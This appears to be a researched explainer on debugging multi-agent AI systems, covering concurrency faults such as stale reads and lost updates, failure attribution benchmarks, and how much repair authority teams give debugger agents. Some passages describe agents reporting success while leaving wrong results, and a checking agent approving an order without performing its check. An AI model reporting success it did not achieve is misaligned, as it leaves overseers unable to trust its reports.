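# AI agents that debug and document asynchronous multi-agent systems, and why teams keep them from making repairs

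## What these agents are, and what it means to let one make repairs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results. A tool is any function the program can call, such as a database query, a web search or a command that edits a file. Companies increasingly put several agents on one job, and when the job goes wrong it can be hard to tell which agent caused the problem, or whether any single one did. Some teams therefore run another agent that reads the records of a failed run and explains the failure, and one that keeps the code's documentation up to date. Many of these teams let the debugging agent suggest a repair but not make it. This is partly because of how agents work and partly because of what "repair" can mean, since an agent can have a great deal of access to a system or almost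 none.

### One agent, then three

An agent is built around a loop, which *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) breaks into four steps: the program sends the model a prompt, the model replies, the program runs whichever tool the reply names, and the tool's output goes into the next prompt. The reply may include reasoning about what to do next, but it is all text, which the program has to turn into an action. A fault can therefore be in the model's choice, in the program that interprets it, or in the tool. A software agent typically goes through the loop several dozen times, and *AgentStepper* cites averages of 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run, depending on the agent.

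Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* defines a multi-agent system as one in which code coordinates several model instances, each with its own conversation. It suggests that newcomers start with an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work and instructs the others.

Suppose a bicycle parts shop uses three agents. The orchestrator receives a request to prepare for a weekend sale. It tells a stock agent to correct the inventory table and a purchasing agent to order whatever the table shows is running low. The orchestrator could make the purchasing agent wait until the stock agent has finished. If both instead start at once and neither waits for the other, they run asynchronously.

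Some designs fall in between. In Anthropic's sample code, the subordinate agents run side by side, but the lead agent waits for all of them before it continues. Anthropic's own research system worked the same way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent using multiple AI agents*, the company wanted to drop the wait but saw unsolved problems with coordination, shared state and error handling. It has since become routine for several agents to work in parallel on the same code repository or server cluster, according to Lyu, Zhang and colleagues' *CoAgent* (2026), which mentions one product that coordinates up to a hundred agents on a job. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) points out that the models inside these systems still learned from turn-based interaction.

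### Why a second run differs from the first

Agents are stochastic: the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. A model writes one token at a time. For each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the program converts the scores to probabilities, and then it usually draws one token at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has four possible next moves: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The scores z are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and the probability of move i is

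p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the odds. At T = 1 the agent looks up the order 64 percent of the time, so in more than a third of runs it does something else. At T = 0.5 the share rises to 87 percent. In a chatbot a different draw might only change the wording. In an agent it can change the tool call, the tool's output then changes the next prompt, and the two runs drift apart from there.

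On shared, hosted services, the same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the highest-scoring token. Computers round their intermediate results, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains how the size of that batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. A prompt's scores can therefore shift in their last digits depending on how many other requests are in the batch. When two tokens nearly tie, this can change which one scores highest, and everything after that token may differ.

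In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines describe sending one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different completions. After they rewrote the low-level routines so that batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 matched. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that, without a fix, the effect is large enough to upset benchmark results. A team that runs its own model can adopt such routines, but one that pays for a model by the call usually can't. The fix also covers only the model call. Runs can still differ because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, databases update, tools fail, and a provider can change the model or the machinery behind it.

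Asynchrony is a separate problem, and it would remain even if both of the shop's working agents were perfectly deterministic, always responding to the same input in the same way. Suppose the inventory table lists 40 brake cables, but the shelf holds 4. If the stock agent corrects the figure before the purchasing agent reads it, the shop orders more cables. If the purchasing agent reads first, it gets 40 and orders none, acting on a value that the stock agent has since changed (a stale read). A small network delay is enough to change the order of the read and the write, whatever the temperature setting.

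In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 example multi-agent systems at least 20 times each and compared the runs in pairs to measure how much the order of events varies. Which agents called which was fairly consistent between runs, with an average overlap of 0.86, where 1 means identical. The order of the calls was less consistent, scoring 0.65. A travel planner whose agents took turns in a fixed rotation scored 1.0 on both measures. These figures don't isolate the effect of asynchrony, because the order also changes when a model picks a different agent to go next.

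### Wrong results without an error

When a program stops with an error message or a tool times out, an engineer at least has a place to start debugging. Other runs finish normally but deliver a wrong result. In a small example from *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), an agent queries a catalogue service for the number of samples that match two conditions, and the service returns a well-formed reply with a success status code and the wrong number.

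About 75 percent of the failures in Ma and colleagues' experiments were silent in this way. The experiments used small models that are now well behind the best, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the share may not hold today. Code can also fail silently. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed cases of generated code that passed its tests but had a security flaw, in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks.

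Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed one personal-assistant system through 22 incidents in eight weeks. In one of them, a bug fed an error page to the model as if it were news, and the model wrote an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). Every automated test passed. People reading the output caught roughly 70 percent of the silent failures. Wu collected only incidents that had gone unnoticed for a while, so the study can show how such faults are discovered but not how common they are.

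Adding a second model to check the first is not enough by itself. In the catalogue experiments, an unprotected agent got 74 percent of answers wrong, and a judge model without independent evidence lowered that only to about 71 percent. An arithmetic check did work: the number of items that meet a condition plus the number that don't must equal the total. When the software withheld values based on such evidence, wrong answers fell to 1.7 percent, though some questions went unanswered.

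### What the records contain

For most failures, the evidence has to come from the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, model calls, tool calls and results in one run. In the typical trace described in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), each entry, or span, has an identifier, a type (such as a model call or a hand-off to another agent), a status, a start time, a duration and usually the input and output. A run produces tens to a few hundred spans.

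For the bicycle shop, a trace would show the purchasing agent's query, the answer 40 and the decision to order nothing, but not that 40 was out of date by the time the agent acted on it. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) criticizes the standard span format for not capturing how fresh a remembered value is, and adds that a stale record at step 3 can surface as a failure at step 18. A trace also doesn't reliably show why the model chose as it did. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can in general reconstruct an agent's reasoning faithfully from its saved state.

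Having several agents makes the record harder to read. In the monitoring system that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes, each agent writes its own log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. A logged command also doesn't prove that the command ran, as Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave*. They collect the operating system's records too and try to match the two. Matching by time can attribute one agent's effect to another when agents overlap, so their software links a command to a process only when it finds exactly one candidate. Even then, it made false matches when the right process was missing from the records. The portable version of the recorder also increased running time by 62 to 409 percent in the three workloads they measured.

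### Where ordinary debugging breaks down

To fix a bug, a programmer normally reproduces it, sets a breakpoint (a point where the program pauses), and steps forward from there while watching the values. The programmer then changes something and reruns the program to see whether the bug is gone.

Hutter and Pradel built AgentStepper so that human developers could apply this routine to agents. It pauses before and after each model call and each tool call, whereas a conventional debugger pauses at a line of code. At a pause, the developer can rewrite the prompt, replace the model's reply, alter the tool call or fake its output, and then resume the run. The tool also saves a version of the code after every tool call. Adding it to three existing agents required changing about 40 lines of code in each.

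In a test with twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates, half used AgentStepper and half used raw logs. On two bug-finding tasks, the AgentStepper group found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts and the raw-log group in 2 of 12. On questions about what an agent had done, the groups barely differed, with median scores of 67 and 64 percent. In one of the bugs, a tool call had returned a success message although the agent's edit never reached the code. The saved versions of the code made the discrepancy visible, which suggests how AgentStepper helped. The study is decent evidence, from a very small sample, that a better display of the record helps people find bugs. All participants worked from recordings of finished single-agent runs, so the study did not test live pausing or cover agents that run at the same time.

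Most of the usual debugging routine works less well with such agents. Reproducing the fault may take many tries, because the models have to make the same choices and events have to happen in the same order. A breakpoint that stops the purchasing agent gives the stock agent time to correct the table, which can make the fault disappear. Pausing every agent together helps, but customers and suppliers will still be active. Stepping still works inside one agent, but the shop's fault comes from the interaction between two. Making a change is as easy as ever, but a successful rerun proves little, because the run might have succeeded without the change. Replay avoids some of these problems by rebuilding an earlier run from recorded results instead of calling the models and tools again.

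### Who may change what

A debugger agent takes over much of the reading by going through another system's traces, logs and code to explain its failures. A documentation agent reads a codebase and writes or updates explanations of it. For the shop, it might note that the purchasing agent never rereads the inventory table before placing an order, a fact that a debugger agent could use. Both run on the same loop as the agents they examine, so they are stochastic and can produce a fluent account that is wrong.

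Neither job requires repair authority, meaning permission to change code, prompts, configuration or running state. Teams can grant that permission by degrees.

1. Observe. The agent collects and measures, and people interpret. The monitoring code in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* works at this level when it records every model and tool call, so that engineers can see which agent is slow.
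2. Explain. The agent names a cause. AgentRx, the subject of Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, checks a failed run step by step against rules that it generates from tool specifications and policies, then names the first step from which the run could not recover.
3. Propose a change. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, writes code and submits it as a pull request, a packaged change that people can review before they merge it into the main codebase.
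4. Apply it after approval. In the shop, a debugger agent at this level would prepare an edit that makes the purchasing agent reread the table, wait for an engineer to approve it, and then install the edit itself.
5. Apply it alone. Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent, which they tested on agents running at the same time, notifies an agent when another has changed something it read. The agent judges whether its plan still holds and redoes the affected steps, while the software reverses writes that landed in the wrong order. No person signs off. The repair covers the agents' actions and leaves their code alone.

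"Advisory" covers observing, explaining and proposing, while a person decides on the change and carries it out. An agent that applies a change after approval differs because it has write access, and only the approval step stops it from altering the system, though the two arrangements can look alike to the engineer. Lyu and colleagues use the word in another sense. They call CoAgent's control "advisory" because the software informs an agent of a conflict and leaves the response to the agent, which then acts without asking anyone.

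## How two agents can both do their jobs and still leave a fault

When Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent in June 2026, they measured a stale read much like the one in the invented bicycle shop example. Two agents worked on the same group of machines at the same time. Each followed its instructions and reported success, but together they left a test release running the wrong software.

### The canary case

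The machines ran Kubernetes, software that starts programs and keeps them running across a group of computers (a cluster). It starts each program from an image, a package containing the program and the files it needs. A canary release runs a new version next to the current one and sends it a small share of real traffic, so engineers can catch problems early. The example in Kubernetes' *Deploy a Release Using a Canary Deployment* has three copies of the stable version and one canary.

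Agent A had to find and repair wrong images. It made three repairs, one of them to a service called geo. Agent B had to set up a canary and planned to copy whatever image geo was using.

In one run, agents A and B worked without coordination. Both began by inspecting the cluster. The canary didn't exist yet, so A didn't see it. B read geo's image, which was still wrong. About 16 seconds in, A replaced geo's image with the right one. B built the canary from the image it had read, so the canary ended up with the wrong one. Both agents finished within 31.8 seconds.

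Running the agents one after the other takes longer, 50.2 seconds, but the canary ends up correct in either order. If A goes first, geo already has the right image when B copies it. If B goes first, it copies the wrong image, but A then finds the canary in its scan along with the other bad services and repairs it.

This comparison is the standard test for concurrent work. A run is serializable if it ends in a state that the same agents could have reached by working one at a time, in any of their possible orders (two for two agents, n! for n agents). A run can pass even if an agent makes a mistake. If B had misread its instructions and copied the wrong service, for example, it could have done the same working alone. Serializability rules out only the faults that come from the overlap, and the canary run fails the test.

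A might well have found the canary if it had scanned again before finishing. Lyu and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they argue that, because every read returned the true state of the cluster at that moment, no stronger model would have acted differently. But A had no reason to expect another agent, and a second scan would only have moved the gap later.

### Why separate things to write don't prevent it

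The fault arose because each agent relied on something the other was about to change. B relied on geo's image, and A relied on its scan being complete. Database engineers call this pattern write skew. Giving each agent its own files or records to change doesn't prevent it. A and B were already separated in this way, since A wrote to three existing services and B wrote only to the canary. Giving each agent a private copy of the data at the start doesn't help either, because both then work from the same outdated data and their changes combine without a conflict.

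*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a constructed example with four coding agents that each own one document. Two of them, responsible for a database migration and its tests, read a shared description of the database while it specifies PostgreSQL. A third agent then changes the description to SQLite. The first two finish documents that are internally consistent but written for the wrong database, and no error appears.

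The same thing happens in ordinary code. In an example from *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes a file that calls a function by name while another renames the function in a different file. Git, the version-control system that most teams use to combine changes, would merge the two edits without reporting a conflict, because it checks only for edits that clash in the text.

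Git does catch many other collisions, and agents' pull requests often overlap. According to *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026), 79 percent of the agent-written pull requests in a set of 33,596 were open at the same time as another one. When researchers replayed pairs of them, about 20 percent of the pairs from the same coding agent had text conflicts. The sample of pairs was deliberately uneven, so the 20 percent figure isn't a rate for GitHub as a whole. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) adds that in 27 percent of the conflicts, one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted. None of these counts would include a renamed function that breaks a call in another file.

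### Lost updates and stale corrections

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures developers blame on poor communication between agents are of this kind, and they use database terms for them. Two of these failures matter here besides the stale read.

A lost update requires two agents to change the same thing. For example, two agents might read the same version of a file. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug elsewhere in the file, and each writes the whole file back. The second write erases the first agent's work. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) produced this fault in Letta, a system where several agents can share a block of memory. Four agents received simultaneous requests to read a shared plan and append their next step. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without an error.

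Khan also reproduced a lost update from a live bug report on deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which a to-do list appeared during a run and disappeared at the end. The project's own test showed that a later step overwrote the list with an empty value. The steps ran in sequence, so the bug is evidence of careless handling of shared state more than of agents colliding.

Keeping every write doesn't guarantee a good result. In the *S-Bus* experiments, Khan had several agents write to one shared text. When the software preserved every contribution, a model acting as judge found contradictions in all of the final texts. When later writes could erase earlier ones, it found contradictions in 86 percent of them.

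A stale correction is one that reaches an agent after that agent has started on the original plan. In the bicycle shop, the orchestrator might tell everyone that the sale starts on Friday, and the stock agent might reply that the delivery comes on Saturday. If the purchasing agent has already booked Friday couriers, the correction has no effect, but someone who reads the messages afterwards will see that the team had the right information.

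### How long model calls widen the gap

Ordinary programs have the same faults, but there is usually little time for them to occur. Yang and colleagues point out that a database transaction takes microseconds and a simple tool call takes milliseconds, while a model may spend seconds or minutes on its next action. Anything the model has read can change during that time.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. If other agents change a value at random moments, λ times per second on average, the chance that it changes at least once during a gap of w seconds is

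P = 1 − exp(−λw)

Suppose the shop's brake-cable count changes about once every five minutes. A conventional program that reads the count and acts on it 10 milliseconds later would use an outdated number about once in 30,000 attempts. An agent that takes a minute to decide would use an outdated number 18 percent of the time.

Faster models shorten the gap between reading a value and acting on it, and Yang and colleagues list faster inference as one remedy. They don't expect better models alone to solve the problem, because conflicts increase as teams add agents. Rereading a value just before acting also helps, as long as the agent doesn't reason at length in between.

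A stale value doesn't always matter. In the *Verified Detection* experiments, Khan reran steps in which an agent had read a field before another agent filled it in, this time giving the agent the filled-in value. An agent that reviewed a document changed its verdict in all 43 cases. An engineering agent, which could also see the original support ticket, changed its answer in 18 of 33. An editing agent that wrote definitions from scratch changed nothing in 100 cases. A model judged most of these differences, and a person who checked 60 of its judgments agreed with 59.

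### What a debugger agent has to work with

B accurately copied the image on geo to the canary, but that image was wrong at the time and has since been replaced. A debugger agent that checks the live cluster a minute after both agents finish would see the right image on geo and the wrong one on the canary. It would naturally guess that B had made a copying mistake, because the best evidence that B copied accurately, the wrong image on geo, is gone.

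The debugger can't tell which agent is at fault by reading the logs one at a time. B's log records a read of geo, a canary built from exactly that image, and a success message. A's log records a scan, three repairs and a success message. B could have reread geo before it finished, and A could have scanned again, but neither omission is more to blame than the other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this "diffuse causation", where the harm comes from the interaction of steps that were each reasonable, so investigators can only attribute it to the participating agents together. A debugger that has to blame one step will blame one anyway. This is a problem for failure attribution benchmarks that accept a single answer, although *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts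 several.

What the debugger needs is one record of both agents' reads and writes, in order, with the values. Finding a stale read is then mechanical. In Khan's definition, agent i reads a value at time r_i and finishes its own write at w_i, while agent j writes to the value at w_j. The read is stale if

r_i < w_j < w_i

and the value that i read differs from the one that j wrote. Khan built a detector for this and used proof-checking software to show that it flags exactly the histories that fit the definition.

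Getting a complete record is harder than checking it. An agent can act on something it read twenty steps ago that is still in its prompt, so the software has no new read to log. In the main workload of the *S-Bus* paper, Khan could see only 26 percent of the information an agent relied on at a given step by watching that step's traffic. A log of the whole session recovers much more, but still less than 70 percent by Khan's corrected estimate.

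The conversation transcript can also show events in the wrong order. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, has a standard component that starts all the tool calls in a model reply at once. Khan gave it five steps that had to happen in sequence, from creating a database to sending live traffic to it. The component listed the results in the order of the requests, regardless of the order in which the calls took effect. In all 33 replies with more than one call, the transcript listed the steps in the required sequence, but in 24 of them the steps took effect out of sequence. In some runs, traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. The tools were simulated and all the calls came from one agent, so the test shows that a transcript can hide these errors, but not how often it does.

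A log of events on a shared clock can reveal some of these faults. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, had coding agents record in a common log which tasks they claimed and changed as they worked. Software could then use the log to identify conflicting edits and races to close the same task, several of which did not appear in the pull-request history.

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) provides the best field evidence on how a debugging agent performs. It follows the coding agent Claude Code through eight database incidents at a company that sends marketing messages. The faulty system was conventional software with many processes running at once, so the study covers concurrency but not a team of agents. In all five incidents that depended on concurrency, the agent first settled on a wrong cause or a fix that failed. In the other three, its first diagnosis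 was right, though one fix dealt only with the symptom.

One of those five closely resembled the canary case. An optimization had widened the gap between reading a batch of rows and updating them, and another process deleted rows during that gap. The agent could read all the code, but as Pinto points out, code shows which orders of events are possible, not which one occurred. The agent started in the test environment by mistake, then investigated a real but unrelated problem from weeks earlier. In another incident, the database's log had the full account of which process was blocking which, but the agent could open only the application's log, which cut that account off partway.

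Pinto concludes that access to live data limited the agent more than reasoning did. The evidence is only suggestive, because four of the five cases also involved a reasoning error, one person did all the classifying, and a cheaper open-weights model handled about 79 percent of the calls. A stronger model might have avoided some of the errors, but no model could have read the missing half of a log message. The "flight recorder" Pinto proposes, which would continuously save lock waits and full deadlock reports, would help whichever was the main limit.

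A debugger's information about the system also goes out of date. Pinto's agent could not query the production database itself, so it wrote queries for a person to run, and the lock in question might have been gone by the time an answer came back. Even a debugger with direct access can base a repair on a stale read, because other agents may change the cluster while it is thinking. If the debugger records the version of each object it read, whoever applies the repair can at least check that those objects haven't changed.

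### How CoAgent handles the conflict

Databases have two standard ways to prevent such faults. With locking, an agent reserves what it reads or writes, and others wait until it has finished. With abort-and-retry, agents work without waiting, and the software checks for conflicts and restarts an agent if something it read has changed. Both methods gave the right result in the canary case, but both took longer than running the agents one after the other.

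Under locking, each agent's broad opening reads blocked the other's writes. A could not change geo while B held a lock on it, and B could not create the canary in the part of the cluster that A had locked. After about 16 seconds, neither could proceed. The software cancelled B's work to break the deadlock, and B then had to wait again for A to finish. Under abort-and-retry, B's opening survey counted as having read everything, so A's repairs invalidated B's entire run and wasted about 32 seconds of work.

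CoAgent keeps the work that is still good. When A's repair to geo landed at 15.7 seconds, the software sent B a message with the changed object's name and new value. Neither agent stopped. At its next step, B reread geo, worked out that only the canary's image depended on it, and corrected the image with a single command, finishing 6.4 seconds after A's write.

Notifying every agent of every change would not work. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x. Both values start at 8. The first agent sets x to 4, so the second sets y to 2, so the first has to set x to 1, and they never stop. CoAgent avoids this by giving the agents a fixed order at the start and sending notifications only from earlier agents to later ones. The first agent sets x to 4, the second sets y to 2, and both stop there, with the same result as if they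 had taken turns.

The fixed order creates another job, because an agent early in the order may write after a later one has already changed the same object. CoAgent then undoes the later agent's write, applies the earlier one and puts the later one back on top. To make this possible, every tool that changes something needs a matching inverse, which its builder registers in advance. A tool that deletes a database, for instance, first saves a copy of the contents. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, have no inverse, and CoAgent holds them back until every earlier agent has finished. (Whether an action can be undone also matters when teams decide what an agent may do alone.)

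Lyu and colleagues compared the approaches on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials of each pair.

| Approach | Canary case | All ten workloads |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s, correct | Baseline for speed and cost |
| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong | About 1.5 times as fast, but correctness collapsed |
| Locking | 53.1 s, correct | Almost no time saved; 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
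| Abort-and-retry | 63.7 s, correct | Almost no time saved; 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s, correct | 1.4 times as fast, with near-baseline token use |

CoAgent's correctness was about 5 percent below the baseline. In 5 of the 100 trials, the agent received the notification but wrongly decided that it didn't matter. The formal guarantee of serializability assumes that agents judge this correctly, so runs with real models are usually serializable, but not always. The trials used a small, cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a better one may well make fewer of these mistakes.

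The guarantee also assumes that agents touch shared data only through tools that declare what they read and write, but agents that work on servers normally run whatever commands they choose. Lyu and colleagues address this with another agent, which builds suitable tools on request and is allowed to read the cluster but not change it. Starting with no tools, it built 25 over 71 tasks. Agents with those tools solved 63 of the tasks, against 45 for agents with free commands, apparently because they used the list of tools as a reminder of what to check. This suggests that CoAgent may be practical to adopt, but it isn't evidence about concurrency.

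The comparison would probably look different where agents seldom conflict, since locks and restarts add much overhead only when they do. On its own workloads, Khan's *Verified Detection* measured about 8 percent more tokens for a form of abort-and-retry in one case, and up to 2.3 times the tokens for locking in the worst case. Yang and colleagues cite a coding system that gives each agent a separate working copy and checks the results when it merges them. It scored 63.3 percent, against 55.5 percent for agents in a shared workspace and 57.2 percent for a single agent. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) also keeps unfinished work isolated from other agents. These designs suit files, which are easy to copy. Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent for systems that are not easy to copy, such as a live cluster.

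### How often this happens

Nobody has a good figure for how often agents collide. The tasks in the two benchmarks that Lyu and colleagues used never compete for the same object. They therefore picked five tasks from each benchmark and, for each one, wrote a second task that was sure to conflict with it. Their results show only what happens once agents collide.

Yang and colleagues suggest that collisions are a large part of the problem. They cite MAST, a public collection of annotated multi-agent runs in which 36.9 percent of failures fall under "inter-agent misalignment", and give stale reads and inconsistent state as the root cause. Khan ran the stale-read detector on the 600 of MAST's 1,242 runs that the software could convert and found no stale reads. Few of those runs had agents reading and writing shared data. The other 642 runs haven't been checked, but on this evidence most of that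 36.9 percent shouldn't count as concurrency faults.

The risk seems to depend mainly on how a team connects its agents. Khan examined 16 common arrangements and found six in which one agent can read a value in the same step as another changes it. When agents ran at the same time in those six, the stale read appeared in 20 of 20 trials with each of three models, and it never appeared in the other ten. Khan also found 34 outside projects on GitHub that mention the error LangGraph raises when two agents write to the same field at once, which at least shows that developers run into such collisions. Khan states that none of this establishes a rate for systems in production. Stale reads leave no error message to search for, so a team that wants to know its own rate has to start by recording what its agents read.

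## Finding the failing agent and step from a log

No single agent's mistake caused the canary fault. Most research on failure attribution deals with a simpler situation, in which agents take turns and one agent's mistake at one step makes the run fail. A debugger agent reads the log and has to identify that agent and step. On the best-known test, good methods now get the agent right about 70 percent of the time and the step about half the time. Those figures depend heavily on how researchers define the right step, and their definitions vary.

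### Who&When and its three prompts

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the problem and introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Each run was an attempt to answer a real-world question with tools such as a web browser. Software assembled 126 of the systems, each for one question, and their logs average about 9 steps. The other 58 logs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five agents, and average about 52 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labeling each log with the agent and step responsible for the failure, and a reason.

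Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of asking a language model for the same answer.

- All at once: the model gets the whole log in one prompt and names the agent and step.
- Step by step: the model sees the log one step at a time and says whether the latest step contains a mistake. The search ends at the first yes.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left. A 52-step log takes about six questions.

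Each approach has a weakness. The first requires the model to find one detail in a long text. The second stops at the first apparent mistake, even if it did no harm. In the third, one wrong answer discards the half of the log that contains the error.

The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the failing agent and 14.2 percent for identifying the failing step. On the long Magentic-One logs, no method found the failing step in more than 9 percent of cases. Reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, weren't good enough for practical use either.

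### What the best methods score now

Since those results, most of the progress has come from preparing the log before a model judges it. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter called DuoTrace, which uses a small neural network trained on successful runs to learn what ordinary steps look like. In a failed run, the network picks out the 20 percent of steps that look least ordinary, and a language model judges only those steps and their neighbors. When added to an existing judging method called CORRECT, the filter raised accuracy over all 184 logs from 62.5 to 72.3 percent for identifying the failing agent and from 41.9 to 50.0 percent for identifying the failing step.

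To reduce token use, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result, follows handoffs between agents backwards, and gives the judge the relevant steps in detail with only an outline of the rest. In its main tests, it was about 2 to 3 percentage points better than the most accurate rival at identifying the exact step, and used 66 to 90 percent fewer tokens. The rivals included CORRECT but not DuoTrace, so it isn't clear whether CoLFA or DuoTrace is more accurate. Half of these tests used *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of much longer failed runs, averaging 156 steps, whose errors arose naturally.

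The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read, which limits what any method can achieve on them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21 percent of Who&When cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the source of the failure from the outputs alone. The paper's own benchmark has 220 failed runs with the full prompts, inputs, tool logs and configuration. For the 44 runs that come from a single coding agent, the task is to name the faulty component.

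| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best of the three 2025 prompts | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, all 184 logs | CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, outputs only | Agent that searches the log | 54% | 17% |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, full record | Agent that searches the log | 65.9% | 30.3% |

The last two rows are the most useful to a team that runs its own agents. On the same failures, the same method identified the failing step almost twice as often when it had a record of what each agent had read. A team can start keeping that record now, whichever debugger it later chooses. Letting the method rerun parts of the failed execution raised step accuracy further, to 33.3 percent.

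Chen and colleagues also found that early mistakes are much harder to locate. In Magentic-One, accuracy was 8 percent when the responsible step fell in the first third of the run and 52 percent when it fell in the last third. An early planning mistake may show no sign until much later, whereas the evidence of a late mistake tends to be close to it in the log. Their experiments used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models would probably score higher.

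### Two definitions of the responsible step

Suppose the bicycle shop wants to order brake cables at June prices. Its agents take turns, and the log has six steps.

1. The orchestrator asks for an order of 50 cables at June prices and tells a checking agent to approve it before it goes out.
2. A website agent updates the shop's opening hours.
3. A file agent opens the May price list by mistake and reports $4 per cable. The June price is $5.
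4. The purchasing agent writes an order for 50 cables at $4.
5. The checking agent is supposed to compare the price with the June list. It approves the order without looking.
6. The purchasing agent sends the order, and the supplier rejects it.

Who&When uses a definition based on correction. The responsible step is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success:

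t* = min { t : the run fails, but succeeds once step t is corrected }

Correcting step 3 would have saved the order. So would correcting step 5, but step 3 comes first, so the file agent is responsible.

Chen and colleagues instead ask when failure became inevitable:

t* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

The run could still have succeeded after step 3, because the checking agent was there to catch this kind of error. After step 5 nothing was left to catch it, so the checking agent is responsible. In a similar example, they blame a verifier that misses a fact another agent invented two steps earlier.

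Both answers are reasonable, and they lead to different repairs. A debugger agent that names step 3 will probably suggest a clearer instruction about which file to open. One that names step 5 will suggest requiring the check, which would also catch other wrong prices.

The second definition is hard to apply literally, because agents are stochastic. Some continuation will nearly always succeed by luck, so "every continuation fails" is almost never strictly true. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, use probabilities instead. They define V(h_t) as the chance that the agent succeeds if it carries on from the history up to step t. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop,

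Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

and the point of no return is the earliest step from which the chance of success stays below 15 percent, with 95 percent confidence at each point.

In the shop, suppose the file agent opens the wrong list 10 percent of the time, and the checking agent catches a wrong price 80 percent of the time. The chance of success starts at 98 percent, falls to 80 percent when the file agent opens the wrong list at step 3, and falls to zero when the checking agent misses the wrong price at step 5. Step 5 is decisive because it causes the larger drop. If the checking agent catches only 20 percent of wrong prices, the chance falls from 92 to 20 percent at step 3, so step 3 is decisive. Which agent deserves more of the blame depends on how reliable the checking agent normally is, which you can't learn from a single log.

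Shen and colleagues measured these quantities by restarting a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs, about 331 restarts per run. The point of no return came a median of 6 steps after the decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, with no single step accounting for half of the loss. These runs each used a single agent, but there is little reason to expect blame to be more concentrated in one step when several agents share the work.

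### How far to trust the labels

People find these logs hard to label even when they agree on a definition. The Who&When experts were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels before discussing them. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 29 Magentic-One logs with questions from GAIA, a test set for general-purpose assistants, and judged the label uncertain in 14.

In 9 of the 14, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake, so there was no one step to find. In 5, two agents shared the fault. One orchestrator, for example, told a web agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. In 7, the reviewers found no clear error at the labeled step at all. (Some logs had more than one of these problems.)

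The uncertain labels had a large effect on measured accuracy.

| Model | 14 uncertain cases | 15 clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 53% |

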